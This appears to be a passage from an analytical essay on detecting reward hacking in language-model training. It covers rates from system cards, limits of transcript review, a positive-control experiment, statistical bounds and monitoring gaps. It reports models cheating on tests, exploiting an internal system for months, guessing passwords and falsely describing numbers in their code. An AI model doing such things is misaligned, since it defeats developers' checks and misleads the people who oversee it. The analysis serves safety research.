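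According to the same section, cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The company sampled episodes at every training step, so the figure covers the whole run. At that rate, a run the size of the invented one would contain about 60 rewarded hacks. A low rate of rewarded cheating doesn't mean that the model rarely tries to cheat. On environments shared with recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

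The card also describes a clean result from weaker models that did not hold for a stronger one. Anthropic had tested its computer-use environments for exploits before training, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its tests. A later audit found that around half of these environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. Weaker models found more of the hacks when Anthropic gave them much more computing time and special prompts. The rates for Mythos 5.1 don't carry over to its November successor, whose card has its own section on reward hacking in training (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

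Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is vaguer, saying that the company "saw little sign of highly surprising actions" when it reviewed the training data. This is also a claim about what reviewers noticed, and "highly surprising" doesn't define what counts as a hack. For the review, an automated system summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, and Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, with a person checking notable findings. The review section doesn't estimate how often this process would miss a hack, and it doesn't describe repeat seeds or a stress test.

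If those 400 transcripts had been a random sample with no hacks, the upper bound on the hack rate would be about 0.75%, which still allows about 11,000 hacks among the 1.5 million episodes. The summaries covered far more episodes, but a summary can leave out the line that reveals a hack. The statement is therefore poor evidence that the environments had no exploits, or that earlier phases of training were clean. The review did find that the model often gave confident answers that its own reasoning didn't support.

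*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a comparison with a positive control. To find out whether their training recipe causes hacking by itself, the researchers trained two models on ordinary coding tasks and also on deliberately hackable ones. They then tested the models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of problems whose tests conflict with the instructions.

| Character training the model had received | Hack rate after ordinary coding tasks | Hack rate after hackable tasks |
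|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5%, unchanged | 52% |
| Rules grounded in values | 6.4%, up from a low rate | 13% |

The 52% rate shows that the test can detect hacking in the first model, which makes the 0.5% rate more informative. But these rates describe finished models, so they don't show whether the ordinary tasks had exploits that training failed to find. The result also depends on the test. On a second benchmark, hacking fell below its original rate in both models, while on a third, the first model's rate rose from 23% to 30%. The results support the claim that ordinary training left the first model's hack rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench at 0.5%, but not the broader claim that ordinary training doesn't cause hacking.

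### Whether careful wording makes clean runs worthless

Even with a bound of 52%, ten clean runs exclude some recipes that people have used. Wong and colleagues' recipe led to hacking in six runs out of ten on the easier problems. A recipe with that rate would produce ten clean runs about once in 10,000 tries. Even if the detector flagged only 59% of hacking runs, ten runs without a flag would occur 1.3% of the time.

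The calculation also helps developers choose which evidence to gather next. Ten more clean seeds would lower the bound from 52% to 29%, while seven more planted exploits, all taken up and flagged, would lower it only to 40%. A report of only "no hacking observed" gives no basis for that choice. How low the bound needs to be depends on the decision. A bound of 52% may be acceptable if a failed run wastes only some compute and the developers can restart from a checkpoint, but it would be far too high if hacking could damage systems outside the training environment.

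### Whether monitoring replaces forecasts

Developers could instead watch the run and stop when hacking appears. This is often sensible, and a forecast might not change any decision about a short extension with a good detector. But a monitor would miss the same kinds of hacking as the detector behind a clean record. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI patched the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the system.

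People can also misread a correct flag. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the environments in a new benchmark, and the few flagged attempts at first looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had falsely described the numbers in its code. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

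Even an early warning may come after the model has learned the behaviour. Anthropic noticed fairly early in Mythos 5.1's training that some computer-use environments rewarded guessing passwords, and removed the affected environments from future runs. The finished model still guessed passwords in every login test. A forecast made before training could have justified checking those environments with a stronger model first. Forecasts also help developers decide how often to read rollouts. The use of Prime Intellect's planted hacks typically rose sharply within about 20 steps, so a team that reads rollouts every 50 steps could miss the entire rise.
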